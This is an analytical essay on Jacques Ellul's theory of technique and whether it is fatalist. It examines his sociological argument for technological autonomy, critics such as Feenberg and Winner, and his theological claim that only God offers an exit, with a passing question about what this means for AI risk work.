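# Jacques Ellul's hope in God and the charge that his theory of technology is fatalist

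## Who Ellul was, what he meant by technique, and what the dispute is about

Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) was a French sociologist and lay theologian who argued that modern technology has become a system that no human institution can steer, and that liberation from it comes only from God. He declined to offer ordinary political solutions. Critics have often called his position fatalist, and his defenders have usually replied that the critics read only half of what he wrote.

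Ellul grew up poor in Bordeaux and later taught the history and sociology of institutions there until he retired in 1980. In 1940 Marshal Pétain's Vichy government, which collaborated with Germany, dismissed him from an earlier post because his father was foreign-born and a student had reported him for saying that nobody should believe Pétain. He took his wife to the countryside, learned to farm, and carried messages between Resistance groups. Ellul played this down in *Perspectives on Our Age*, a volume of radio interviews from 1979. He said that he had no job and that the Germans had arrested his father and might arrest his wife, so joining the Resistance was "necessity, not virtue". He had become a Christian in 1932, already influenced by Marx and with no intention of giving up Marx's ideas. After the war he sat as a layman on the National Council of the Reformed Church of France, a Calvinist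 church.

Jacob Van Vleet, in *Primary Influences on Ellul's Dialectical Worldview*, a chapter of his 2014 study of Ellul's theology, counts over fifty books by Ellul and quotes his remark that they were really "one long book" in many chapters. Four of them matter most for the charge of fatalism. *La Technique* drew little notice when it came out in 1954. It was published in English in 1964 as *The Technological Society*, after the novelist Aldous Huxley recommended it to an American research centre. *The Technological System* (1977, English 1980) and *The Technological Bluff* (1988, English 1990) developed the same theory further. *Hope in Time of Abandonment* (1972, English 1973), a work of theology, contains his fullest account of hope.

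Scholars cite *The Technological Society*, first published in 1954, more than Ellul's later books on technology. Using Google Scholar, the American sociologist Frank Elwell (2026) reports in *Technique and Control* that it had 321 citations in 2024, while *The Technological System* had a moderate number and *The Technological Bluff* hardly any. He adds that some of these citations may be only passing references to technological determinism.

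### What technique means

In *The Technological Society*, Ellul (1954) defines technique as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency", relative to a given stage of development, "in every field of human activity". He does not mean a knack or machines, which are what English readers are likely to understand by "technique" and "technology". He means "every field" literally. People arrive at a method rationally when they compare alternatives and choose by calculation instead of following tradition. Efficiency is absolute in the sense that specialists want the best method that calculation can establish, not merely one that is better than someone else's. It is relative to a stage of development because a better method may be found later.

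Technique began with machines, and Ellul described the machine as technique in its pure form, but he thought machines now made up only a small part of technique. One of his examples is a technique of friendship, though he does not elaborate on it. Suppose a woman moves to a new city, feels lonely, and studies how people make friends. She learns to repeat a new acquaintance's name, to ask two questions before she talks about herself, and to write within three days. She keeps the habits that get results and drops the others. She uses no machine, but this is technique in Ellul's sense because she has turned making friends into a procedure that she judges by its results.

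Ellul accepts that people have always had methods, and says that even picking fruit involves one. He therefore distinguishes the technical operation, which is any action that follows a method towards an end, from the technical phenomenon, which appears when people apply deliberate reasoning and awareness to the method itself. A swordsmith in Bechuanaland (now Botswana) arrived at a good shape for a sword without any calculation, whereas the ethnologist André Leroi-Gourhan reasoned deliberately about weapons when he tabulated the efficiency of Zulu swords and arrows by the standards of modern weaponry. People who reason this way first multiply the available means and then keep only the most efficient. Once they are aware of the gains, they look for similar ones in matters they had formerly left to habit or chance. Ellul calls the outcome "the quest of the one best means in every field".

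Besides machines and intellectual tools such as card indexes, Ellul identified three large areas of technique: the economic, from the organisation of labour to national planning; the organisational, which covers administration, law, police and armies; and the human, from medicine to propaganda, where people are themselves the material. He disagreed about the second with the historian Arnold Toynbee, who believed that an age of organisation was succeeding the technical age and would remedy it. Ellul answered that organisation is technique applied to social life, so Toynbee was proposing to dig a new hole to fill an old one. A ministry that supervises machines falls under the definition just as the machines do. The definition is so wide that it settles some questions in advance. Anyone weighing the claim that institutions cannot steer technique has to ask how much of it comes from observation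 and how much from the meaning of the word.

English translators tended to keep "technique" in Ellul's sociological books but write "technology" in his theological ones, as Willem Vanderburg points out in his prefaces to the published volume of his 1979 interviews with Ellul. Vanderburg, who had done several years of postdoctoral work with Ellul before the interviews, restored "technique" in the volume's second edition. In English translations of Ellul's religious works, "technology" therefore generally has the wider meaning of "technique."

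### Two series of books

Ellul kept his sociology and his theology in separate books. In his sociology he studied only large groups and long trends, and left out whatever a sociologist cannot observe, including God and the private decisions of individuals. His theology starts from the Bible. According to EBSCO's reference article on him, he tried to set the two face to face rather than synthesize them. Ellul called this method dialectic, meaning that he held two contradictory terms together without eliminating either.

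In *The Skeleton Key*, the introduction to his study, Van Vleet compares Ellul's work to two parallel rails on one railway track, a comparison Ellul himself liked. He holds that every book on one side has a counterpart on the other. *The Technological Society* goes with *The Meaning of the City*, a study of cities from Genesis to Revelation, and *The Political Illusion* goes with *The Politics of God and the Politics of Man*, a study of the Second Book of Kings. Two pairs do not prove that all fifty books follow this pattern, but they show that the arrangement was deliberate.

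Someone who reads only Ellul's sociology finds a closed system described by an author who declines to say how to get out of it. Van Vleet's main example of such a reader is Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who murdered three people in a campaign against industrial society. His brother said that *The Technological Society* had become Kaczynski's "bible", and the FBI found several of Ellul's books on technology in his cabin but none of the theological ones. Van Vleet thinks the same partial reading explains why the historian Lewis Mumford called Ellul's work "fatalistic" and the philosopher Andrew Feenberg called it "pessimistic" and "deterministic". Van Vleet also expects the theology to seem shallow when read alone. The theological books promise release from the system that the sociology describes, and a reader who doesn't know that system may not see why the release matters.

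Van Vleet seems to be right so far. His point explains why so many readers find no way out in Ellul, but it does not show that the way out leaves human beings anything to do. A theory in which no human being can change the outcome is still fatalist about human action, even if God can change it.

### Determinism, fatalism, pessimism and quietism

Van Vleet says the one-sided reader sees a fatalist who calls for the overthrow of the system. This description is also odd, because overthrowing the system would be pointless if the outcome were the same whatever anyone did. It mixes several different accusations, as much of the writing on Ellul does. John Coleman, in a 2012 review of *The Technological Society* that Elwell quotes, found the book "almost deterministic and, even, fatalistic", as if fatalism were simply a stronger form of determinism.

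In this dispute, determinism is the view that technology fixes the course of society whatever people want. Fatalism is the view that the outcome will be the same whatever anyone does. Pessimism is the expectation that things will turn out badly, and quietism is withdrawal from action, regardless of what one believes action would achieve.

Suppose the last bank branch in a small town may close, now that people can bank by telephone. The librarian is only a determinist. She thinks the telephone settles how the town will bank, whatever the townspeople would prefer, because each of them will find it quicker on a busy morning and stop going in. The branch would survive if they kept going, but she is sure they won't. She expects the town to be better off, and she gives evening classes in the new system. The baker is only a fatalist. He believes the directors have signed the branch away because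 they wanted the building, not because technology made them do it, and that nothing anyone does can now change that. He expects no great harm, but he stands outside with a placard out of loyalty to the cashiers. The schoolteacher is a pessimist. She thinks a campaign could save the branch but expects this one to fail because her neighbours bicker, and she still gives up her weekends to it. The doctor is a quietist. He believes the campaign will probably win and the town will be glad of it, but he stays at home because he thinks people should keep out of public quarrels.

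Once pessimism, quietism and fatalism are distinguished, some familiar arguments about Ellul prove less than they are meant to. Reviewers who show that his forecasts are gloomy establish only that he was a pessimist. Elwell, who admires him, thinks there is "more than a grain of truth" in that charge, but considers it beside the point because a social theory should be judged by whether it fits the facts. Defenders who cite his part in the Resistance and the church council show that he was no quietist, but this doesn't clear his theory of fatalism, since a fatalist can also protest, as the baker with the placard does.

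Determinism and fatalism are the hardest pair to tell apart. A fatalist must hold that acting differently would not change the outcome, while a determinist can hold that it would but that people will not act differently. John Wilkinson, who translated *The Technological Society*, came close to this distinction in his introduction to the English edition, saying that for Ellul there are other ways out but "nobody wants any part of them". Wilkinson meant this as a denial of determinism, but it denies only fatalism, since a determinist could agree with it.

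Ellul knew of the accusations early, and in a January 1964 foreword to the American edition he addressed pessimism, determinism and fatalism in turn. He said he was not a pessimist by nature or by doctrine. He conceded more on determinism, granting that social mechanisms press hard on everyone, but he thought people were no more determined than their ancestors, only "differently determined". He rejected fatalism outright, saying that he had described what was probable and that it would become inevitable only if people gave up their responsibilities. But these are his own assurances about his book, and its argument may commit him to more than he admits.

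### The end of history, and the two questions

Eschatology (from the Greek for "last") is the part of Christian teaching that concerns the end of history and God's final act, and "eschatological" describes whatever has to do with them. Ellul believed that the end, though still to come, already bears on how people should live, and he was not interested in calculating its date. An engaged couple are in a somewhat similar position, since they already save money, turn down other offers and make plans as people who are going to be married. Wilkinson describes Ellul's Christian as someone who stands where the present world and the world to come intersect, and whose task is to testify to the truth of both.

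The charge of fatalism can arise from Ellul's theology as well as from his sociology. Van Vleet reports that, for Ellul, history ends in the salvation of everyone, and an ending that God guarantees seems at first to be one that nobody's actions can change. Much depends on whether God guarantees only the final destiny of persons or also what happens to a society in the meantime, including whether its members keep any freedom.

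The first question is whether Ellul's position is fatalist, either in one of its two halves or in the two combined. The second is what his position implies for work on AI risk, the possibility of catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* recalls a conference on technology whose editor wrote that people must put it "in the control of reason" if they are to avoid its disasters. Ellul sent the conference a long essay doubting that such control was still possible, and the participants argued over it. People who work on AI risk today have an aim much like the editor's, and the laws, technical standards and safety research they rely on are all technique by Ellul's definition. If he was right, they may have reason to stop, or a reason to go on that does not depend on their chances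 of success.

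## Why Ellul finds no exit inside the technological system, and whether this is determinism

Ellul never set out his case as a proof. In the second chapter of *The Technological Society* he describes modern technique under a series of headings and leaves readers to gather from them why nobody can steer it. He passes quickly over rationality and artificiality, which other writers had already discussed, and gives most of the chapter to six further characteristics. The New Atlantis lists five of the six and leaves out the linking of techniques, although the argument is much weaker without it. In the order of an argument, with Ellul's conclusion at the end, the characteristics come to this:

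1. Automatism: where calculation shows one method to be more efficient than its rivals, people adopt it, and those who keep an older method lose out to those who don't.
2. Self-augmentation: technique grows through countless small improvements by people who take its value for granted, so it grows without anyone deciding that it should, and it does not go backwards.
3. Monism: all techniques share one character and form a whole, so nobody can keep the good ones and refuse the bad.
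4. Linking: each technique creates needs that only further techniques can meet.
5. Universalism: technique spreads to every country and into every part of life.
6. Autonomy: therefore technique develops by its own requirements and not by political, economic or moral choice.
7. Closure: therefore the technological system absorbs every exit that people attempt from inside it.

Ellul presents autonomy as an observed characteristic alongside the other five, but it makes better sense as their result. A sociologist can observe facts such as people adopting the efficient method, or one invention creating a demand for the next. That technique develops by its own requirements can only be inferred from such facts, and the inference may be a bad one.

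### From the loom to the cinema

Ellul's own example of linking begins with cloth, and it also illustrates the other characteristics. In 1733 John Kay patented the flying shuttle, which let a weaver work much faster. Weavers then ran short of yarn. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, of the 1760s, made up the shortage and soon produced more yarn than the weavers could use, so Edmund Cartwright built a power loom in the 1780s. Machines on this scale belonged in factories, and the factories made more cloth than local people could wear. Factory owners needed commercial methods to sell it, banks and joint-stock companies to raise capital, and better transport to carry the cloth away. Workers moved to where the machines were. The cities they crowded into needed planners and, because life there was hard to bear, amusement on a large scale. Ellul puts the film industry at the end of the chain.

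The position of a hand weaver in 1820 illustrates automatism. He can legally keep using his old loom, but the mills sell cloth for a little less each year. He has to match their price, and eventually he goes to work in a mill or goes hungry. Ellul compares the choice between two methods to a choice between three and four, where four is larger regardless of anyone's preferences. He thinks a person in this position no longer chooses and only registers a result.

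Self-augmentation describes the work of inventors and of the thousands of forgotten mechanics who improved on their inventions. Kay wanted faster weaving and was not thinking about spinning or the cinema. Ellul adds two laws. Technical progress is irreversible within a given civilization, and it grows geometrically because a discovery in one field has uses in several others. Medieval builders had lost the Roman art of making concrete, but since the first law applies only within a given civilization, Ellul can answer that the civilization had changed by then too.

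Monism is the hardest of the six to accept, since the obvious objection is that people could have had the mills' cheap cloth without the slums. Ellul replies that people who say this misunderstand what the use of a technique is. A man who runs his neighbour over with a car has committed a crime, not found a different use for the car. The use of a technique is the way of operating it that gets the result, and that often includes its unpleasant features. His best example is the police, who need to know what everybody is doing to be sure of catching criminals, so efficient policing means watching honest people as well. In the same way, a steam engine that drives two hundred looms pays for itself only if two hundred people turn up at the same hour, so the factory bell and the fines for lateness come with it. The slums are different, since weavers' children sleeping five to a bed did not make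 any loom run faster. Monism seems true of some harms and false of others, and Ellul gives no rule for telling which.

The links of the chain vary in much the same way. Weavers could not go on working faster without more yarn, so the shuttle did create a need for something like the jenny. In the cinema's case, "need" means little more than "opportunity", because tired workers in Manchester needed some relief on a Saturday night but could have found it in choirs and allotments, as many did.

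Universalism has a geographical and a qualitative side. Geographically, technical methods spread from country to country. Bombay had cotton mills in the 1850s and Osaka had them in the 1880s, and a government that wanted to keep European powers out had to acquire the methods that made those powers strong. Qualitatively, people extended these methods from the mill to the school, the hospital and the holiday. The New Atlantis gives the example of standardized testing in American schools. Once the tests exist, everyone involved works on better ways to meet the standard and stops considering what the children are being educated for. The tests come to involve publishers, scoring technologies, laws and officials that no teacher or parent controls.

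Ellul argues that all this makes technology autonomous. Somebody makes a decision at each step, but the previous step has left only one sensible choice. His model is the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor, who treated the industrial plant as a closed organism with no purpose outside itself. According to *The New Atlantis*, Ellul's clearest case is the adoption of automation by industry and the military, where the possibility came first and the economic, political and moral reasons followed. Ellul accepts that people govern individual techniques, as when they operate machines or build roads, but he denies that anybody governs the whole. One can agree that technology is autonomous without disliking it. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the magazine *Wired*, holds this view in *What Technology Wants* (2010) and is delighted about it.

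By the late 1970s Ellul thought the stage of the merely "technological society" was past. "Technology has become a system," writes Ellul (1980) in *The Technological System*. He attributed this largely to the computer, which carried information between techniques that had until then worked side by side, so that a change in one now spread to the rest. But he distinguished the system from the society that contains it. He thought society still had its quarrels, superstitions and confusion, and that the system disturbed it without turning it into a machine.

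### Politics, ethics, revolution, better technique

Ellul sat on the Bordeaux city council for less than a year after the war and came away convinced, as The New Atlantis reports, that politicians are powerless against the bureaucracy. *The Political Illusion* (1965) develops this into a theory. Suppose a minister must decide what kind of power station to build, and his engineers recommend one design. He can approve their choice, or he can reject it and do worse by the standard on which his voters judge him, cheap and reliable electricity. Politicians remain free where technique does not determine the best option, but Ellul considers those matters trivial or short-lived. Changing the regime does not help either. The Soviet Union and the United States both built dams and steelworks, though they disagreed about who should own them.

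Ellul did not think ethics offered a way out either. "Technique tolerates no judgment from without and accepts no limitation," he wrote in a passage that The New Atlantis quotes. As an example of this attitude, he cited the French politician Jacques Soustelle's remark that the atomic bomb was necessary because it was possible. Ellul knew that many people have moral objections to particular techniques, but he argued that a moral rule gradually loses its hold on conduct if it reduces efficiency, while habits that suit technique, such as punctuality and a willingness to adapt, come to be treated as morality itself. This is shrewd about punctuality, but it is doubtful that the argument covers the rule against experimenting on patients without their consent, which greatly hinders medical research and which doctors enforce more strictly now than they did in 1930.

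In *Autopsy of Revolution* (1969) Ellul argued that past revolutions left the state stronger than they found it, and that a party which means to win must arm, organise and make propaganda like its enemy. A revolution worth having would therefore need another target. Autonomies' *Jacques Ellul the necessary revolution* (2023), an essay on an anarchist website, opens with his answer, which is that it would have to attack each member of society, along with his behaviour and beliefs, to free him from "the chains he worships (gilded perhaps, but still chains)". Ellul said people would also have to accept less efficiency in every field, a lower standard of living, fewer great public works and the decline of mass culture, and he thought those unwilling to do so were not ready for the revolution. This obstacle differs from the one the minister faces, because Ellul says that hardly anyone will accept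 these losses, not that a society which accepted them would find itself back in the system.

The remaining exit is better technique, such as cleaner engines, safer drugs and better-informed planners. Ellul argued against this in his essay for the 1962 conference and again in *The Technological Bluff*. He held that all technical progress involves some loss, raises more problems than it solves, has bad effects that are inseparable from the good ones, and has effects that nobody foresees. Widening a city road to relieve congestion, for example, attracts more cars, and there are plenty of similar cases. But Ellul has no way of counting problems, which he would need to show that progress always raises more than it solves. Vaccination ended smallpox, and it is hard to see how its side effects add up to more than the disease did. Ellul was more convincing on grander schemes. When scientists of his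 day promised a transformed humanity by the year 2000, he asked how anyone proposed to achieve this socially and politically, and he could think of no adequate means except a totalitarian dictatorship.

### What the 1964 foreword concedes

Read on its own, the second chapter seems to describe necessity, but the foreword Ellul wrote for the American edition considerably changes how it reads. He writes there that he has "not set out to prove anything", and in particular that he isn't trying to show that man is determined or that technique is bad. A reviewer for the magazine *Reason* did not believe him and complained that a personal philosophy dominates what purports to be sociology. The reviewer may be right about the tone, but Ellul is quite precise in the foreword about the status of his forecast, and that matters more than his temperament.

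Ellul answers the charge of pessimism by saying that the only question is whether things are as he describes them, and he invites readers who call him a pessimist to ask what prior beliefs about human freedom lie behind the word. He also denies being a fatalist, a denial he repeated in a later interview. He says the course he describes becomes inevitable only if people give up their responsibilities, by which he means settling for a trivial life of adaptation and success and not even considering making a stand. His forecast therefore depends on what people do.

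He then names three events that could change the course of technological society. A general war might destroy so much that any survivors would no longer have a technological society. A growing number of people might become fully aware of how technique threatens their personal and spiritual lives, and resolve to assert their freedom by disrupting its development. Or God might intervene and change human nature or the direction of history. Ellul leaves all three out of the book because, he says, sociology cannot study them.

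The possibility of a general awakening matters most to the charge of determinism because people inside the system would bring it about by deciding against the system and succeeding, without a catastrophe or a miracle. If this could happen, the claim that the system has no exit is false about what is possible and can be true only about what to expect. Ellul even calls the recognition of necessity the first act of freedom.

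Elsewhere in the foreword, however, Ellul makes this awakening hard to understand. He says that an individual's acts and ideas do not, here and now, influence social mechanisms, and that society is a reality of its own that cannot be explained by adding individual actions together. Withdrawals that change nothing individually can together close a bank, but a bank run does not reconcile Ellul's two statements, because it is a sum of individual actions. He never says how the awareness of many individuals would change the direction of society, and the usual way to bring that about, organising people, is technique by his definition. Someone persuaded by the foreword knows that the course could change, but has little idea what to do about it beyond becoming aware and telling others, as Ellul did by writing the book.

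Ellul also thinks that technique shapes what people want. The techniques in *The Technological Society* include schooling, advertising and propaganda, which all influence people's wishes. *The Technological System* adds that anyone who thinks about technology today does so from within the system and has already been changed by it. If this influence were complete, nobody would want to leave the system, and the condition in the foreword would be empty. But Ellul could not have written his books if it were complete, and presumably he would agree. He therefore describes a tendency that holds while people stay passive, and a set of pressures that keep them passive. This is quite a strong kind of determinism, but it isn't fatalism, since on his account people who acted differently would get a different result.

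Ellul's own history of technique also counts against necessity. He asks why technique took off in nineteenth-century Europe after centuries of slow growth. The New Atlantis summarises his answer as five conditions that came together: a long accumulation of knowledge, a growing population, an economy both stable and adaptable, a clear intention throughout society to exploit technical possibilities, and social plasticity, meaning people's readiness to give up old taboos and group loyalties. At least one of these was a matter of what people wanted. Ellul can reply that technique now maintains these conditions itself, and he does say this of plasticity, citing rural districts that broke up and sent their people to the factories. But if the rise of technique depended on a widespread intention, a widespread change of intention ought to affect it.

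Ellul's readers tend to run together autonomy and determinism, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. Hanks and Hanks, in *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff*, treat them as separate theses, with the "bluff" of Ellul's last book on technology as another. Autonomy concerns what drives technique, and determinism concerns what technique does to society. If a king ordered a canal out of vanity and the canal then determined which towns grew rich for the next two centuries, that would be determinism without autonomy. If looms kept improving by a logic of their own while Parliament taxed the mills and gave the weavers pensions, that would be autonomy without much determinism.

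### Frankenstein's monster at Santa Barbara

The first public dispute in America over Ellul's argument took place before *La Technique* had appeared in English. In March 1962 the editors of the *Encyclopædia Britannica* brought about two dozen experts to Santa Barbara, California, to discuss technology for a week. Ellul did not attend but sent a summary of the book. The radar pioneer Robert Watson-Watt attributed Ellul's pessimism to a life spent among books, unlike his own upbringing on wood shavings and iron filings, but this did not answer the argument. Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, had little objection except that the notion of technique was too broad. Walter Ong, a Jesuit priest and professor of English, agreed with much of the essay but said that Ellul "makes technology a Frankenstein's monster".

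Ong had a point about Ellul's prose, which constantly describes technique as tolerating, demanding and refusing things, as though it had a will. A defender can restate these sentences as claims about people, whose separate actions can produce a result that none of them chose and no other will directed. English speakers dropped the word "thou" over several generations without any of them deciding that the language should lose it. Willem Vanderburg gives an example closer to Ellul's subject in his preface to the radio interviews with Ellul. As a graduate student in the applied sciences, he noticed that each piece of research he and his colleagues did was plainly an improvement, but the world that emerged from it all was nothing like what they thought they were contributing to.

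But this translation removes the apparent impossibility, which came from describing technique as something that tolerates and refuses. If technique is only what a great many people do, it would change if they did something else. A defender needs to explain why they don't, even when they would like to, and the best explanation available is competition. A mill owner in 1840 might have gladly run a ten-hour day if his rivals did the same, but alone he would have gone bankrupt. Everyone in the trade could have preferred the shorter day and still worked the longer one, without any agent called technique imposing it on them. I think this is the most defensible part of automatism, but people sometimes solve this kind of problem by binding all the competitors at once.

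### Choices, contests and the bicycle

Andrew Feenberg's *Questioning Technology* (1999) argues that technical considerations alone rarely determine a single design. Feenberg emphasizes the case of British textile manufacturers, who once built machines to suit the height of the children who worked them. When reformers in the 1840s tried to restrict factory labour, the owners predicted ruin. Parliament passed the restrictions, the trade survived, and machines built for adults came to seem natural. Feenberg concludes that the groups who fight over a technology help decide what counts as efficient, and that engineers later treat the result as a purely technical standard.

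Sociologists who study how social groups shape technologies have collected many such cases. The best known is the bicycle, which Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker examined in a 1984 essay. Young men liked the high-wheeled model of the 1870s because it was fast and dangerous, but the danger put off women and older riders. When the air-filled tyre appeared in 1888, its makers offered it as a cure for vibration. Sporting cyclists, who didn't mind vibration, laughed at it until bicycles fitted with it began to win races. For a time, then, there was no single best bicycle, because riders wanted different things. Ellul's comparison with three and four works only after people have agreed on what to measure.

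Ellul has a partial reply. The air tyre's success on the track, a measured result, ended the argument over it. The groups that disagreed also all wanted a bicycle that did something more efficiently, and none of them wanted to stop making bicycles. The case studies show people choosing among techniques, whereas Ellul's thesis is about technique as a whole. That distinction is fair, but a society that can choose whether its mills employ children has some control over how it lives, and *The Technological Society* leaves little room for such control.

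### Whether anything could count against the theory

The reply also exposes Ellul to a worse objection, that he can make his theory fit any event. In November 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent not to start up a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it has never run. The voters refused an expensive and efficient technique. A follower of Ellul can say that Austria went on using electricity, some of it from countries with reactors, that German engineers later trained at the idle plant, and that a referendum campaign is itself a technique. All of this is true, but if it saves the theory, it is hard to see what the Austrians could have done that would have counted as an exit.

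Ellul's claim that the technological system absorbs resistance is ambiguous. It can mean that people who resist a technique use organised methods to do it. This is true of nearly every attempted exit, but only because Ellul's definition of technique covers nearly every organised method, and it does not show that the resistance fails. The claim can also mean that resistance ends by strengthening what it opposed, as revolutions have strengthened the state. That would be a serious discovery, but it is sometimes false. The campaign against the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, for example, did not lead to more reactors in Austria. Ellul argues that there is no exit in the second sense, but his claim survives such counterexamples only in the first.

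Ellul's defenders needn't give up the theory for this reason. They could restate parts of it in a form that events could refute. For instance, historians could collect cases of countries refusing a profitable technique and check whether they generally reverse the decision once their competitors have it, and how long this takes. The results might well favour Ellul, but they would show only how often countries reverse such decisions.

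### What Winner keeps

Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, did something close to this in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He looked for what might be true in the widespread sense that technology is out of control. One part is what he calls drift, in which people introduce technologies for limited purposes and end up with many consequences that nobody intended. Another is what he calls the technological imperative. A technology works only if its surroundings meet certain conditions, so people who adopt it must also rearrange much else. This is a more modest version of Ellul's claim that techniques are linked. A country that wants cars must have roads, fuel, repair shops and licences, but it doesn't need a particular kind of film industry.

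Winner's most useful addition is "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have. For example, an electricity company with spare capacity advertises electric heating, lobbies its regulator, and warns of a shortage when its next project needs approval. Particular people are responsible for each of these actions, and a journalist could identify them. In this version, technology's autonomy is a matter of degree and comes from large organisations with interests to protect.

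Winner also returned to Frankenstein. In Mary Shelley's novel, Victor runs away from his creature on the night it comes to life and takes no responsibility for it. Disaster follows from this neglect, not from the creature being unstoppable. Winner thought modern societies treat their technologies in much the same way, adopting them and then ignoring the way of life they bring. He proposed that people should sometimes dismantle or disconnect a technology to learn what it had been doing to them. This proposal makes sense only if people can still steer technology to some degree.

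### Resistance or impossibility

Even if the first five premises were true without exception, they would not show that exit from the technological system is impossible. They describe what people do when an efficient method is available, and people who always do something may still be able to do otherwise. To conclude that there is no exit, Ellul would have to add that people will never accept a loss of efficiency large enough to matter, or will never manage to accept it together. He declines to add this in the 1964 foreword and in *Autopsy of Revolution*, where his list of sacrifices would be pointless if the sacrifices could achieve nothing.

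Once we allow for their exceptions, the premises support the claim that the technological system strongly resists steering. The resistance should be greatest where rivals compete, where everyone agrees on the measure of success, and where much else already depends on the technique. It should be weaker where one authority can bind all the competitors, as Parliament bound the mill owners, or where people still disagree about what they want a thing to do, as they once did about the bicycle. Ellul did not draw these distinctions, but his evidence supports them better than it supports his sweeping conclusion.

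This leaves a difficulty for Ellul's theology. He held that liberation comes only from God, but if human beings could change the system with great sacrifice, they do not obviously need God to free them from it. His claim that only God can do so needs some support besides his sociology.

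## Why Ellul says the exit must come from God

Ellul's sociology shows at most that a technological society is very hard to steer, which leaves people some room to free themselves without God. He ruled this out because he thought that a society or a person takes a new direction only when something contradicts the old one, and that nothing inside the technological system can contradict it for long. This view comes from his method, which he called dialectic and which combined ideas from three earlier thinkers.

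### Marx, Kierkegaard and Barth

*Dialectic as Method in Public Theology* (Neville, 2008) quotes Ellul's simplest definition of dialectic, a procedure that "does not exclude contraries, but includes them". For example, a father may believe that he must let his daughter make her own mistakes and also that he must keep her safe. He can't give up either belief, and he has no formula for weighing them. He has to decide again whenever she asks to stay out late, and over the years his decisions change what it means to trust her and to protect her.

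Karl Marx taught Ellul to look for contradictions like this in society. Marx thought history passed through six stages, from tribes that held property in common to a communist society without classes. As Van Vleet explains in *Primary Influences on Ellul’s Dialectical Worldview*, Ellul did not share Marx's certainty about the stages still to come. In an interview quoted in Gill's *Jacques Ellul*, Ellul recalls asking himself in the early 1930s whether Marx, if he were still alive, would see the ownership of property as the decisive social fact, and concluding that Marx would choose technique instead.

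Ellul took from the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard the idea that each person contains a contradiction between freedom, which belongs to the spirit, and necessity, which belongs to matter, and has to live in the tension between them. Kierkegaard thought that choice joins the two, and Van Vleet says that Ellul gave this role to hope. Ellul also adopted the Swiss theologian Karl Barth's idea that people decide freely within God's own free decision, so that neither decision cancels the other.

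Ellul's refusal to combine his sociology with his theology came partly from experience. In the mid-1930s he tried to be both a Marxist and a Christian, but by 1938, Gill reports, he had concluded that every attempt to combine the two ended with Marxism absorbing Christianity. He also wanted to use his sociology and his theology to criticise each other, which he could do only if he kept them separate. Neville contrasts him with the theologian Paul Tillich, who presented Christian teaching as answers to the questions of modern culture. Ellul thought this led to compromise, and called the Bible "the book of questions God asks us".

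Scholars disagree about how far Ellul refused to unite the two sides. Van Vleet says that the method Ellul shared with Barth "strives toward synthesis", while Gill quotes Ellul as rejecting any "artificial or philosophical synthesis". They may mean different things by the word. Van Vleet means a unity of opposites in Christ, and Gill says that for Ellul any resolution comes through a crisis in a person's life, never through an intellectual operation. Ellul could believe that God unites the two sides and still decline to do so in his own writing.

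### The argument from dialectic

In 1981 Ellul contributed an epilogue, "On Dialectic", to a volume of essays about his work, and he later reused it almost unchanged as a chapter of *What I Believe* (1987, English 1989). His argument for God as the only source of liberation has this form:

1. A society takes a new direction only if something contradicts it.
2. The technological system absorbs every contradicting term that arises inside it.
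3. Therefore a term that could change its direction must lie outside it.
4. Only the Transcendent lies outside it. This is Ellul's term for God considered as what the system cannot absorb.
5. Therefore only God can open a way out.

To support the first step, Ellul gives the examples of an unchallenged society, a party without rivals and a church without heretics. Each, he writes, is "enclosed within the permanent repetition of its own image" and sees no reason to change. He adds that opposition is not enough, since the opposed terms must also affect each other over time and lead to a new situation. Two neighbours who exchange the same insults for thirty years contradict each other, but their situation stays the same.

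The first step has to be about changes of direction, because on Ellul's own account technique changes constantly without anyone opposing it. The philosopher D. J. Wennemann, quoted in Wauzzinski's *Technological Pessimism* (1994), reads him in roughly this way. According to Wennemann, technique develops mechanically and its results are predictable, while the contradicting term introduces something that nobody could have predicted. Even so, the step is doubtful. Neville objects that Ellul treats every such transition as an explosion, although people sometimes change one another's minds amicably. A banker may also quit to keep bees just because he has enjoyed helping with a neighbour's hives. Ellul could answer that beekeeping contradicted his work at the bank, but if whatever prompts a change counts as a contradiction, the first step is true by definition and we learn nothing about society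 from it.

The second step is the claim that the system is closed, and Ellul's own wording is often weaker than the argument requires. In a passage on dialectic quoted by Wauzzinski, Ellul says that people must attack society unceasingly and yet "all our efforts will tend to maintain this society", which leaves room for exceptions. *Ellul and Technique*, a text on the website of the International Jacques Ellul Society, defines technique as a system with "almost exclusive" relationships among its elements, in which a change in any element modifies the whole. On that definition, people could alter the system from within, though they might not be able to choose what it became. If the system only resists change strongly, the argument shows that help from outside would be very useful, but not that it is necessary.

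The fourth step seems false at first, because much besides God lies outside the technological system. Ellul himself distinguished the system from the society around it, with its quarrels and superstitions, and he thought a general war could end technological society. A defender can reply that technique will reach the quarrels and superstitions in time, and that a war or an earthquake may wreck a society without offering the survivors a different way to live. Whatever is outside the system would then have to meet two conditions. Technique must be unable to absorb it, and it must be able to address people who live inside the system. Ellul's remarks on the word "dialectic" suggest the same conditions, because he finds both distance and conversation in its Greek root. The Christian God meets both, since Christians believe that he is beyond history and that he entered it in Jesus.

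But other candidates might fit as well. Many philosophers hold that cruelty is wrong whatever anyone thinks about it. If they are right, no ministry can alter this truth, but a clerk in the ministry can still come to recognise it. Ellul would probably reply that a truth cannot free anybody who lacks the strength to act on it. That may be so, but the reply depends on a belief about human weakness that the argument from dialectic doesn't supply.

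### Proof or confession

Even if every step were sound, the argument would not show that God exists. A man at the bottom of a smooth-walled well can work out that he will never leave unless somebody lets down a rope, but that doesn't show that anyone is up there with a rope. To conclude that people can be rescued, Ellul has to add that God exists and is willing to act, which he believes because of the Bible.

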